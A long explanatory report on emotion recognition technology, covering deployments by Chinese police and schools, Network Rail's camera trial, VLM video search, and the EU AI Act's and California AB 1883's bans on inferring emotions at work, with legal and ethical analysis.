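| EmoKit | Planned a trial of its interrogation technology with police in Qujing |
| Alpha Hawkeye | Ran trials at railway and subway stations in several cities, though some may have involved only face recognition |
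| Miaodong | Received recordings of interrogations from police in Liupanshui |

ARTICLE 19's report draws on company websites, news stories and academic papers, so it is stronger evidence that companies sell the technology to police than that the technology works or that officers use it every day. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their sales. But the report names sellers, products and buyers, which makes its claims easier to check than those in an anonymous account.

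The evidence of accuracy is much thinner. Miaodong reportedly said its software's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% after police shared the interrogation videos. Those figures mean little without knowing what counted as a correct answer. Xinktech worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video for emotion. A model trained on those labels learns to reproduce the officers' judgments of suspects' emotions, and the officers may already believe the suspect is guilty.

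Stories of successful arrests leave out the people stopped by mistake. A local news story credited Alpha Hawkeye's system with helping to catch 153 "criminals" at Yiwu railway station in a year. Its headline was about people carrying two different identity cards. Without knowing how many innocent passengers the system flagged, we can't tell whether it did better than random checks.

*China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse* (2021), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a highway checkpoint where an AI system flags nervous-looking passengers and officers find drugs in their car. The article also calls for stronger privacy rules.

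The Guardian contacted several companies from ARTICLE 19's report, but only Taigusys responded to its interview request, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Taigusys sells emotion recognition for prisons, police interrogations and schools. It has claimed its prison system can help prevent violence and self-harm by alerting staff to inmates with "abnormal emotions".

### An engineer's account from Xinjiang

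An anonymous software engineer told the BBC's Panorama that he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic minority. He is the only source for the allegation, which appears in the BBC report carried by RNZ as *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021).

The engineer said he placed the cameras three meters from the person being tested. He also described police chairs that lock a detainee's wrists and ankles in place. The software analyzed small changes in the face and skin and produced a pie chart with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind. He said the software's purpose was "pre-judgement without any credible evidence".

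He showed Panorama five photographs of Uyghur detainees and said police had tested the system on them. The BBC did not name him or his employer because he feared for his safety. ARTICLE 19 found that Xinktech had reportedly sold an interrogation system in Xinjiang, which makes his account more plausible but doesn't confirm that these tests took place or show how common they were.

The Chinese embassy in London did not respond to questions about emotion recognition in Xinjiang, but said that the region fully guarantees the rights of all ethnic groups. It denied a separate allegation that Chinese companies had developed face recognition to identify Uyghurs.

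If the engineer's account is accurate, the test could hardly separate guilt from fear, because almost anyone locked into a metal chair in a police station would be anxious. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch, who saw the BBC's evidence, objected that the system treated understandable nervousness as a sign of guilt. Even if a large red segment correctly showed that a detainee was afraid, it would not show whether the detainee had committed a crime.

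### Emotion recognition in Chinese classrooms

Eleven of the companies in ARTICLE 19's report sell emotion recognition for education. The best-documented example is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which introduced a system from the camera manufacturer Hikvision in 2018. The school said it tested the system on only two tenth-grade classes.

Cameras at the front of the classroom scanned students' faces every 30 seconds. The software sorted facial expressions into seven categories (the six basic emotions and neutral) and distinguished six behaviors, such as reading, writing and raising a hand. Each student got an A, B or C. According to the school, the only behavior that counted against a student was resting their head on the desk. Twenty minutes into each lesson, a screen showed the teacher which students were not paying attention. Monitors in the hallways showed how many students were making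 "sour faces".

Administrators said the system didn't store video, kept its data on local servers and analyzed only groups of students. The last claim is hard to reconcile with individual grades, and one teacher said students' names appeared on the screen. The same teacher had never criticized a student because of it.

Students noticed that attentive classmates sometimes got a C. Some found that they could get the system to rate them as attentive by staring straight ahead. One said they no longer dared to be absent-minded in class. But where a student looks is not a reliable sign of attention, since a student can follow the lesson while looking out the window.

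The founder of another company, Meezao, described a preschool trial in which its software detected fear on many children's faces when an athletic-looking male stranger came in. He presented this as a way to protect children from abuse. But few one-year-olds made the expected fearful face in the masked-stranger experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, so software that looks for such faces could miss many frightened children.

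ARTICLE 19 found some reports that the school in Hangzhou had scaled the system back and others that it had removed it. At another school, students unplugged a different company's cameras the day before their final exams.

### Network Rail's ticket gates

Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras in 2022 at six large stations: Euston and Waterloo in London, Glasgow Central, Leeds, Manchester Piccadilly and Reading. The trial mostly focused on safety and crime, including trespassing, overcrowding and slippery floors.

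One part analyzed passengers. *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023), written for Network Rail by Cisco, which supplied the cameras, describes a camera at each station, usually at the ticket gates, that took pictures of people as they crossed a virtual line. The system sent the pictures to Amazon's image-analysis software, Rekognition, which returned each person's apparent sex, age range and emotion, such as happy, sad or angry.

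Cisco suggested that the emotion data could measure customer satisfaction and the demographic data could help increase advertising and retail revenue. It also advised more caution about the emotion results. A passenger who frowns at a ticket gate may be annoyed about a late train, looking for a ticket or thinking about work.

Nobody measured the accuracy of this part of the trial. Cisco says it couldn't tell which images had gone to Amazon, so it had nothing to check the results against. Cisco repeats Amazon's claim of more than 80% accuracy but doesn't say whether that figure covers sex, age or emotion.

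The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the documents through a freedom of information request and published its findings in June 2024. Lancefield (2024), in *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, reports that a Network Rail spokesperson then said no analysis of emotions had taken place. The company acknowledged sending images to Amazon's software to record demographic details. It also said it always complied with surveillance law and worked with the police to make sure its use of technology was proportionate.

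This denial seems to conflict with Cisco's report, which lists emotion among the information that Rekognition provided. Both could be true if the software returned emotion labels that nobody at Network Rail used. But passengers might reasonably object to a company estimating their emotions without their knowledge, even if it never uses the estimates.

Railnews' *Network Rail admits AI passenger scans* (2024) reports that Network Rail had ended the demographic part by the time the trial became public. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law. The Commissioner does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

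The same trial had better results with things that people could check on video. At Reading, the software couldn't reliably recognize a bicycle theft, but it could recognize a person with a bicycle, so police officers could jump to those moments instead of watching hours of footage. Bicycle thefts fell by 72% from the year before, and courts convicted 13 people. Cisco gives no figures for similar stations without the cameras, so we don't know how much of the drop came from the software.

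### Searching stored video with a written description

At Reading, developers had to train the cameras to recognize bicycles. With a VLM, an officer could search for almost anything by typing a description. In the simplest design, a model like CLIP compares the officer's words with every stored frame and ranks the frames by how closely they match.

Here is an invented example with three frames:

| Frame | Match with "a person with a bicycle" | Match with "a nervous person" |
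|---|---|---|
| A man pushing a bicycle | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| A woman running for a train | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| A man looking at the departure board | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The first search clearly picks out the man with the bicycle. The second ranks the woman first, although she is only late and the three scores are nearly the same. A ranked search always puts some frame first, even if nobody in the video is nervous. A camera that saves one frame per second produces 64,800 frames in 18 hours. If an officer asks for the 50 best matches for "a nervous person", the program will return 50 frames, whether 500 frames show a nervous person or none do. A minimum score could remove weak matches, but the police would need to know how nervous people actually look in order to choose one.

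There appear to be no well-documented cases from 2025 or 2026 of police or border officers using a general VLM to infer emotions, either live or in stored video. Outsiders could have difficulty discovering that an officer was searching video for emotions, because the officer could use a general search tool without buying anything sold as emotion recognition.

More footage is likely to become available for this kind of search. Network Rail's *Rail Industry Visual Safety & Security Systems Strategy* (2026) would connect Britain's separate railway camera systems and give the British Transport Police faster access to live and recorded video. The plan runs to 2034 and includes AI that warns staff about unsafe situations.

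An officer who searches video for nervous people can't check the results just by looking at them, as they could when searching for a bicycle. The officer can see whether a person looks nervous, but would need evidence from outside the video to learn whether the person was nervous, and why.

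## The European Union's ban at work and in schools

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union has banned employers from using AI to infer the emotions of applicants or staff from their faces or voices, and schools from doing the same to students. The ban is part of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, did not include the ban in its first draft in 2021, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

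### The text of the ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act covers AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". It bans selling such a system in the EU, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies even if an applicant consents, and it doesn't require proof of harm.

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioral traits, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The EU's data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they can identify the person. The AI Act has no such condition, so a program can fall under the definition even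 if it cannot identify the person it analyzes.

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data. Read literally, it would also ban a program that infers an applicant's mood from an email. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) instead limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, for consistency with the rest of the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

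Recital 44, part of the Act's introductory statement of reasons, refers to "serious concerns" about the science, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability as key shortcomings. These are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues used in their 2019 review, and the guidelines cite an article about that review. The recital also describes the technology as intrusive, potentially discriminatory, and especially risky where one side has much more power, as employers and schools do.

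The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

### Smiles, fatigue and written words

The guidelines explain the limits of the ban with pairs of similar examples:

| Outside the ban | Banned |
|---|---|
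| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Inferring from a frown that an employee is angry with customers |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Measuring employees' boredom |
| Inferring emotion from the words of a text | Inferring an employee's emotion from how they type |
| Detecting anger in a call-center customer's voice | Detecting anger in a call-center employee's voice |
| Tracking where a student looks during an online exam | Using the same system to detect the student's anxiety |
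| A language app with emotion recognition that someone uses privately | The same app when a school requires it |

The smile example distinguishes a facial expression from an emotion. Software may report that an employee lowered their brows (action unit 4), but it may not infer that the employee is angry. Calling the result an "angry attitude" doesn't avoid the ban, because the European Commission counts such attitudes as emotions.

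A hiring program could still score applicants on a facial movement without naming any emotion, as HireVue's old models could. Under the guidelines, detecting an obvious expression falls under the ban only if the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion. A model that lowers an applicant's score for lowered brows, without inferring an emotion, might therefore fall outside the ban, although the applicant would lose the job either way. Other rules on hiring software and discrimination would still apply. HireVue's measure of applicants' excitement would be much harder to defend, since the Act lists excitement as an emotion.

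Fatigue and pain are outside the definition because the Act treats them as physical states. Boredom is covered, and so is a student's interest or attention if a school uses an emotion recognition system to infer it. The classroom cameras in Hangzhou, which sorted students' expressions into emotions and reported who wasn't paying attention, would be illegal in an EU school. But a tired driver and a bored student can both have half-closed eyes, so the same measurement could be legal or illegal depending on whether the program uses it to infer fatigue or boredom.

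The ban's distinction between faces and text also doesn't closely match what the technology can reveal. Biometric data includes typing rhythm but not the typed words. HireVue now scores only a transcript, which would presumably be outside the ban even if the scoring inferred emotions. Yet El-Tawil and colleagues found that transcripts of monologues can also reveal feelings to some extent.

The ban's definition of "workplace" covers remote work, and it protects applicants, trainees, volunteers and people on probation as well as current staff. An employer may not monitor the mood of a team in video calls, even to prevent conflicts. But call-center employees may practice with an emotion recognition tool if the results don't reach the human resources department and can't affect their job.

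The ban doesn't cover customers. A supermarket may use cameras to look for a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, as long as it has safeguards and doesn't track its employees. At a football stadium, cameras that look for aggressive behavior will also film the security guards. The guidelines allow this because assessing the guards isn't the system's main purpose, but its operator must make sure the system doesn't harm them.

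### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the safety exception to look for theft or fraud. Employers may measure the stress or concentration of people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals if a lapse would create a specific danger. Employers may not use the results to judge performance, and they should first consider less intrusive methods.

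The strongest case for an exception is monitoring workers who handle toxic chemicals, because one who panics could kill someone. But this justifies only systems that detect the danger well enough to prevent accidents. A program that confuses concentration with distress might keep interrupting the most careful workers. An employer could test a system by comparing accident rates with and without it, as with driver-fatigue cameras.

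General monitoring of stress is still illegal, and so is software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff. The ban could prevent an employer from noticing that someone needs help, but an employee with depression may have good reasons not to want the employer to know, and can get help from a doctor without being watched at work.

The guidelines require a certified medical device for medical treatment. They also allow emotion recognition that assists autistic employees or students, or makes work and school more accessible for people who are blind or deaf. For example, a tool could infer a colleague's emotions to help an autistic employee understand them, even though the colleague may not have a disability or want the help.

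It isn't clear whether an ordinary chatbot qualifies for the medical exception. Suppose a blind employee points a phone at colleagues in a meeting and asks how they are reacting. The guidelines include accessibility in this exception, but they don't specify whether the tool must also be a certified device. The employee could avoid the problem by asking for a description, such as "her brows are lowered and she is leaning toward the screen". A description would also be more reliable than "she is angry", because the employee knows what the meeting is about and can interpret the movement in context.

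Other laws, including data protection and employment rules, still apply to uses that the exceptions allow. An EU country may protect workers further by banning medical uses too.

### What police, border agencies and shops may still do

Outside work and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which means it is legal but must meet extra requirements. Providers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Police and border agencies may therefore still use the technology, including systems like iBorderCtrl. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

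Most of these requirements aren't in force yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment left the ban on emotion inference unchanged:

| Rule | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in schools | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
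| Duty to inform people | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for other emotion recognition systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

Systems already in use before the new date have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A police force that started using emotion-recognition cameras in 2026 could therefore use them for almost four years before the high-risk requirements applied, although it would still have to follow other laws, including data protection law.

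Anyone who uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it by the time they first encounter it, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. But the notice doesn't have to give the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. A shop could put up a sign about emotion recognition without telling customers whether it wants to improve service, sell advertising or catch thieves.

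Police may not have to tell people that a system is analyzing their faces. The European Commission's *Article 50* describes an exemption for systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. A secret camera may help an investigation, but people who don't know about the analysis can't challenge its conclusions.

### When a recruiter asks a general chatbot

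The Act was easier to apply when employers bought emotion recognition as a separate product. A recruiter in France could now upload frames from a video interview to a general VLM, ask "How does this applicant feel?" and get the answer "anxious".

The company that developed the chatbot and offers it in the EU under its own name is the provider. The employer is the deployer, the organization that uses the system under its own authority. A recruiter who follows the employer's instructions isn't personally the deployer. Responsibility would be less clear if the recruiter used a private account against company policy, because the employer didn't decide to use the chatbot, but assessing an applicant isn't a purely personal activity. An employer outside the EU is also covered if it uses the chatbot's answer in the EU.

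Under the European Commission's interpretation, the employer has broken the law because the system inferred an emotion from an applicant's face during recruitment, with no medical or safety reason. This is a violation even if the answer was wrong or the recruiter ignored it.

Asking "Which emotion does this face appear to show?" instead probably wouldn't avoid the ban. That question is about perceived emotion, whereas the Act refers to people's emotions, but the guidelines also cover a system that finds someone is *showing* an angry attitude. "Is the applicant smiling?" would be different. If the model answers only "yes" and the recruiter concludes that the applicant is happy, the recruiter has made the inference, not the AI.

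The ban should still apply if the employer argues that the chatbot isn't an emotion recognition system because its provider sells it for writing and analysis. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies, for example in instructions and advertising, but Article 5(1)(f) bans the *use* of AI systems to infer emotions. The guidelines apply this ban to general-purpose systems and count misuse as use, whether or not the provider's terms prohibit it.

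The provider of a general-purpose model may not know whether a picture comes from a job interview or a family video. The guidelines expect providers to prohibit illegal uses in their terms and give customers suitable instructions. Providers should act if they learn that a particular employer is breaking the rules, but they shouldn't monitor all their customers. Providers' own limits on emotion inference could help them show they took such steps.

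The extent of a provider's duty is unsettled. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban may apply to a company putting a system on the market if the technology *can* infer emotions. Taken literally, this could include almost any VLM. The guidelines' discussion of general-purpose systems is less strict, and instead tells employers and schools not to use them to infer emotions. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the bans because the fines are so high.

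It is also unclear what a VLM bases its answer on. It might call an applicant anxious because of the words in a subtitle or something in the background, neither of which is biometric data. CLIP, for example, has neurons that respond both to facial expressions and to written emotion words. An employer could claim the model hadn't relied on the face, and a regulator could reply that the recruiter had uploaded a face and asked how the person felt. Either side would find it hard to prove which cue produced that particular answer.

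Uses that the ban allows raise a similar problem. Someone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. A shop that sets up a general VLM to rate customers' moods could become a provider in this way. It is less clear whether an employee who asks a VLM once to rate a customer's mood has changed the system's purpose.

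### Who enforces the ban

National authorities supervise employers and schools. Since the 2026 amendment, the European Commission's AI Office has supervised most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can supervise organizations that use these systems only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. In the recruiter's case, the national authority would usually investigate the employer, while the AI Office would investigate the chatbot's provider.

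EU countries had until August 2, 2025, six months after the ban took effect, to designate the authorities that would enforce it. Some were late, and the European Union cited these delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It is unclear whether any authority had, by December 2026, fined an employer or school for inferring emotions. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that employers obey the ban.

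Anyone can complain to an authority, but an applicant is unlikely to know that a recruiter put the interview into a chatbot. The duty to inform doesn't solve this, because an employer who breaks the ban has little reason to disclose it. An authority might have to rely on a colleague who reports the recruiter, or on records kept by the employer or the chatbot's provider.

### Do the reasons for the ban fit its limits?

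The evidence on faces is a strong reason to keep emotion recognition out of hiring. Employers benefit from faster screening, but the mistakes harm applicants.

But unreliability doesn't explain why the ban applies only to work and education. If the technology is too unreliable to judge job applicants, it also seems too unreliable for border officers to use. A traveler wrongly labeled as deceptive could miss a flight or be refused entry to a country.

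The imbalance of power explains more of the ban. An applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse to be analyzed, and students have to attend school. This is a good reason not to treat consent as enough to make the practice legal. Employers could rely on consent under Illinois's video interview law. A customer who sees a sign about emotion recognition, by contrast, can often go to another shop. But the argument doesn't justify the exception for police, because someone under interrogation has even less freedom to leave than an employee.

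The importance of preventing attacks isn't enough to justify police use, because the evidence from SPOT and iBorderCtrl doesn't show that watching for signs of fear or deception prevents them. Supporters can argue that preventing an attack is more important than choosing a good salesperson, which would be a reason to accept some intrusion from a system that worked.

### What if the software were accurate?

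In the dissertation *Emotional privacy* (2026), the philosopher Alexandra Prégent of Leiden University asks what would happen if emotion recognition worked as intended, whereas arguments against the technology often depend on its mistakes. Prégent argues that people need emotional privacy to control how they present themselves and to manage different social roles, and that this privacy also helps hold society together.

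In a related book chapter, *Technosocial risks of ideal emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Prégent defends "expressive discretion", roughly the freedom to decide which emotions to show. For example, an employee who is furious with a manager may stay polite so that they can keep working together. If software reveals the anger to the manager, the employee loses that choice. The manager may also start to trust the software more than what the employee says or does. Prégent concludes that greater accuracy doesn't automatically justify using such systems, and can sometimes be a reason to restrict them.

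The earlier interview calculation, which used partly invented numbers, shows how this could happen. It covered 1,000 moments, and applicants were angry in 50 of them. Compare a program that reports anger at every scowl with an imaginary one that never makes a mistake:

| | Program that relies on scowls | Perfect program |
|---|---|---|
| Times it reports anger that isn't there | 95 | 0 |
| Times it reveals real anger | 15 | 50 |

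The perfect program never labels a calm applicant as angry, but it exposes more than three times as many moments of real anger, including those that applicants had been able to hide.

Unreliability in recognizing emotions would therefore no longer be a reason for the ban. The employer would still need to show that the emotion matters for the job.

Better accuracy would prevent only some discrimination. A program that read everyone's emotions equally well would not mistakenly label one group angry more often than another. But an employer could still use its accurate readings to reject applicants who seemed depressed, or to find out which employees resented a new policy.

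The arguments from privacy and power would become stronger if the technology became more accurate. A wrong guess can harm an applicant without revealing what they feel, but a correct one gives the employer information that the applicant may have deliberately withheld, while the applicant learns nothing comparable about the recruiter. These arguments could support a ban at work even if every scientific objection to the technology were wrong.

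People also read each other's emotions without asking permission, and a good interviewer may notice that an applicant is nervous, so inferring an emotion isn't always unethical. But software could do this for every applicant and every minute of the working day, and store the results. Whether that is acceptable depends on who learns about the emotion, what they do with the information and whether the person can keep some feelings private.

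Prégent recommends regulating the technology according to how it affects the social functions of emotional expression. By that standard, the EU's exclusion of written text from its ban would be hard to defend if a program could infer an employee's feelings as accurately from emails as from video. An autistic employee's private use of an assistive tool would be easier to defend than a manager's use of the same tool to rank staff.

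Accurate software could also help some of the people whom current systems misjudge. The applicant who scowls while straining to hear a question would benefit if the program labeled the expression "concentrating" instead of "angry". But the recruiter could also learn from the same program that the applicant was desperate for the job, and might then offer a lower salary.

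## California's 2026 ban on inferring workers' emotions

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883), which bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (*California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, 2026). The law covers a wider range of information than the European Union's ban but probably doesn't protect job applicants.

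Newsom signed three other laws on AI at work the same day (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One of them, Senate Bill 947, bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker.

### What the law bans

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans employers from using an AI-based "workplace surveillance tool" on employees to recognize, infer or predict a person's emotional state or to collect neural data.

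A workplace surveillance tool is any system, application or device that collects, or helps collect, information about employees by means other than a person observing them directly. The information can concern their activities, communications, behavior or bodies. Video cameras, microphones and location trackers are all examples. The law doesn't apply when a supervisor sees an employee scowl and decides that the employee is angry, because the supervisor isn't using such a tool.

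The law doesn't define "emotional state". Anger and sadness clearly qualify, but it's less clear whether stress, boredom and fatigue do. The ban also isn't limited to inferences from biometric data, so an employer who used AI to search employees' emails for signs of resentment could break the law.

Neural data is information obtained by measuring the activity of someone's nervous system. A headband that records brain waves collects neural data, but a camera used to infer from a person's face whether they are concentrating does not. An employer can break this part of the law without inferring any emotion.

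### Employees, contractors and applicants

AB 1883 protects employees of private companies and of state and local government, including public universities and school districts. It also applies to a company that uses staff supplied by a labor contractor. It doesn't cover independent contractors.

The law doesn't mention job applicants. It defines "employ" as to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", and a recruiter who interviews someone hasn't yet done any of these. A California recruiter who asks a VLM whether an applicant's scowl means anger probably isn't violating AB 1883, although other laws on hiring or privacy may apply. An employee who applies for a promotion is already protected. Someone working a trial shift might be too, because the employer has permitted them to work.

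### How the bill changed

The bill's author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, had proposed a broader bill, AB 1221, in 2025. Proskauer's *Somebody's Watching Me* (2025) explains that it would have banned facial, gait and emotion recognition and barred employers from using surveillance to infer information such as religion, health or immigration status. AB 1221 never got out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

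AB 1883 started with many of the same bans and lost most of them. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which collects every version of the bill and the committee analyses, shows the main changes:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April 13 | The ban on tools that incorporate emotion recognition became a ban on using tools to infer emotions. Legislators added a safety clause. |
| May 18 | Legislators added an exemption for some federal aviation and defense work. |
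| July 2 | They removed bans on inferring union activity or protected characteristics, among others. The emotion ban now applied to any AI surveillance tool "capable of" inferring emotions. |
| August 13 | They removed independent contractors and workers' right to sue. |
| August 21 | They replaced "capable of" with "for" and "workers" with "employees". |

The last change matters most for general-purpose models, because almost any VLM can label an emotion if asked. Suppose a warehouse uses a VLM to check security video for blocked fire exits. Under the July wording, the warehouse could have broken the law because the model was able to label employees' emotions. The final wording would apply only if the warehouse used the model to do so.

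The April changes also removed a definition that limited emotion recognition to biometric and physical information, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate, so the final ban can extend to emails. Legislators may not have intended this, since the examples of emotion recognition in the later committee analyses still involve faces, voices and bodily signals.

The August 21 amendments also narrowed the definition of an employer. Earlier versions had included anyone who controlled "access to work or job opportunities", and the removal of those words is further evidence that the law doesn't protect applicants.

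The Senate passed the bill 28 to 9 on August 28, and the Assembly approved the final version 56 to 8 on August 30.

### The safety clause and the federal exemption

AB 1883 still allows an employer to use such a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet" the ban's criteria. It isn't clear whether a tool used for safety must also fall outside those criteria.

Barnes & Thornburg reads the clause on safety tools as allowing them only when they don't use AI to infer emotions or collect neural data. Without that limit, an employer could use even an emotion-inferring tool to ensure safety. HR Dive, a trade publication, summarizes the clause more broadly, as permitting surveillance tools that ensure safety.

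The narrow reading makes the clause nearly pointless, because tools outside the ban are legal anyway. Under the broad reading, an employer could monitor everyone's mood by arguing that angry employees are dangerous.

The bill's history leaves the question open. Until July, the clause excluded safety tools whose AI made inferences from a worker's emotional or neural data. Legislators deleted that condition, which suggests they wanted to allow such tools. But the condition also mentioned several bans they were removing at the same time, so they may only have meant to shorten the clause.

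The federal exemption covers the development of aircraft for US airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The employer must also show that the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A defense contract alone therefore doesn't allow a company that builds military satellites to track the mood of its payroll staff.

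### Arguments in the legislature

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that emotion recognition may misread cultural differences and wrongly label some speech as aggressive. The psychological evidence gives good reason to worry about such errors, at least for faces, but Bryan's main example concerned voices. Bryan said that MetLife and Humana had used Verint software to check whether call-center employees sounded happy and receptive, and that supervisors received reports on who had needed the most suggestions.

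The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected to emotion recognition even if it works, because employees' feelings are private. It also pointed out that California's existing privacy law doesn't cover public employers or many small companies.

A Senate committee analysis cited Cornell University research that found people monitored by AI complained more, performed worse and were more inclined to quit. The effect was weaker when the monitoring seemed designed to help them improve. This research concerns AI monitoring in general, so it supports limits on surveillance more than a ban on inferring emotions.

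Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the state to regulate how employers use the results rather than impose a complete ban. They listed uses they considered legitimate, including detecting unsafe driving, identifying thieves and flagging inappropriate behavior toward customers. Software can do much of this without inferring an emotion. For example, it can detect a phone in a driver's hand or an employee shouting, and a manager can then find out why.

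Local governments worried that the bill would interfere with ordinary security tools and with how they respond to threats of violence. They also said that some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction". An Assembly committee disagreed in its analysis, because companies already sell such technologies, including Affectiva's emotion software and SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to detect fatigue. The committee added that whether these tools work as advertised is an open question.

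### Penalties and enforcement

California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, may investigate employers, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors may sue too, although their general power to enforce labor laws expires in 2029 unless legislators extend it. A court can award punitive damages and attorney's fees, and can order an employer to stop violating the ban.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define a single violation. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the total could grow quickly if courts count every employee, use or incident. Suppose a call center monitors the mood of 200 employees over 20 shifts:

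| What counts as one violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| The whole monitoring program | $500 |
| Each employee | $100,000 |
| Each employee on each shift | $2,000,000 |

The original bill set the penalty at $500 "per employee for each violation". Legislators deleted "per employee" in April, which gives employers an argument against the larger totals.

It is also unclear whether employees can sue. Legislators removed the section that let employees claim damages, but the law still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty. Another California law, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets employees sue for civil penalties over violations of the Labor Code, which now includes AB 1883. Courts may have to decide whether employees can use that act to enforce AB 1883.

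Employees may have trouble discovering violations because AB 1883 doesn't require employers to disclose their surveillance tools. Another 2026 bill, AB 1898, would have required notice of AI tools at work, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee didn't advance it. A Senate committee expected enforcement of AB 1883 to cost the Labor Commissioner's division about $2.5 million a year.

### A mood camera, a chatbot and a fatigue alarm

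An office commits the clearest violation if it installs cameras that label each employee "happy", "stressed" or "angry" and send managers a daily report. The cameras are surveillance tools, the labels come from AI, and the employer uses them to recognize emotional states. It doesn't matter whether the labels are correct or whether a manager acts on them.

The answer is less certain if the vendor changes the report to "smiled 14 times", because a smile is a facial expression and the law bans inferences about emotional states. "Appeared happy" is harder to defend because it describes a perceived emotion, which a court could easily treat as an inference about how the employee felt.

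A store might also point the cameras at customers and film its cashiers in the background. The law covers AI that an employer uses "on employees", so the store could argue that it uses the software only on customers. That argument would fail if the store kept mood reports on the cashiers.

After a video meeting about layoffs, a manager pastes a screenshot into a general chatbot and asks which team members seem angry. The ban clearly covers this purpose, but the chatbot may not count as a surveillance tool. The employer could argue that it doesn't, because the meeting software collected the picture and the chatbot only analyzed it. The Labor Commissioner could reply that the chatbot collects employee data whenever someone uploads it, and that the definition of a surveillance tool includes any application that "facilitates" collection.

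The manager also has to be acting for the employer, which is likely if they are deciding whom to keep on the team and less likely if they are only curious and use a private account. If the manager asks only for a list of attendees and the chatbot adds that one person looks upset, the word "for" probably protects the employer, because nobody used the chatbot to infer an emotion.

A truck's fatigue alarm that detects only closed eyes should be legal under either reading of the safety clause, because closed eyes aren't an emotional state. If the alarm reports "drowsy", the employer would have to argue that drowsiness isn't an emotional state either. That argument seems right, but California's law doesn't settle the question, unlike the EU's AI Act.

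A brain-wave headband could detect the same fatigue but would collect neural data. It would be legal only under the broad reading of the safety clause. The same is true of a camera that warns the trucking company that a driver is angry. If the driver is an independent contractor, AB 1883 doesn't apply to any of these devices.

### Comparison with the EU and other states

| | California's AB 1883 | The EU's ban |
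|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees | Applicants, staff and students |
| Information covered | Anything a surveillance tool collects, including text | Biometric data, according to the European Commission |
| Exceptions | Safety, though its extent is unclear, and some federal aviation, space and defense work | Medical and safety reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $500 per violation, plus possible punitive damages | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
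| Start date | January 1, 2027 | February 2, 2025 |

The EU bans both the sale and the use of emotion recognition for the workplace, while California bans only its use by employers. A vendor in California can therefore keep selling cameras that infer mood, and its customers bear the legal risk. For a large employer, that risk may be small, since a $500 penalty matters only if courts count many violations or award punitive damages.

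The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the bills it sponsored the first of their kind in the country. Some other states have narrower rules. According to HR Katha, a human resources publication, Illinois limits the use of AI to analyze video interviews and Maryland restricts facial recognition. The Illinois law does cover job applicants, whom AB 1883 seems to leave out.

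## Developers' own limits on emotion inference

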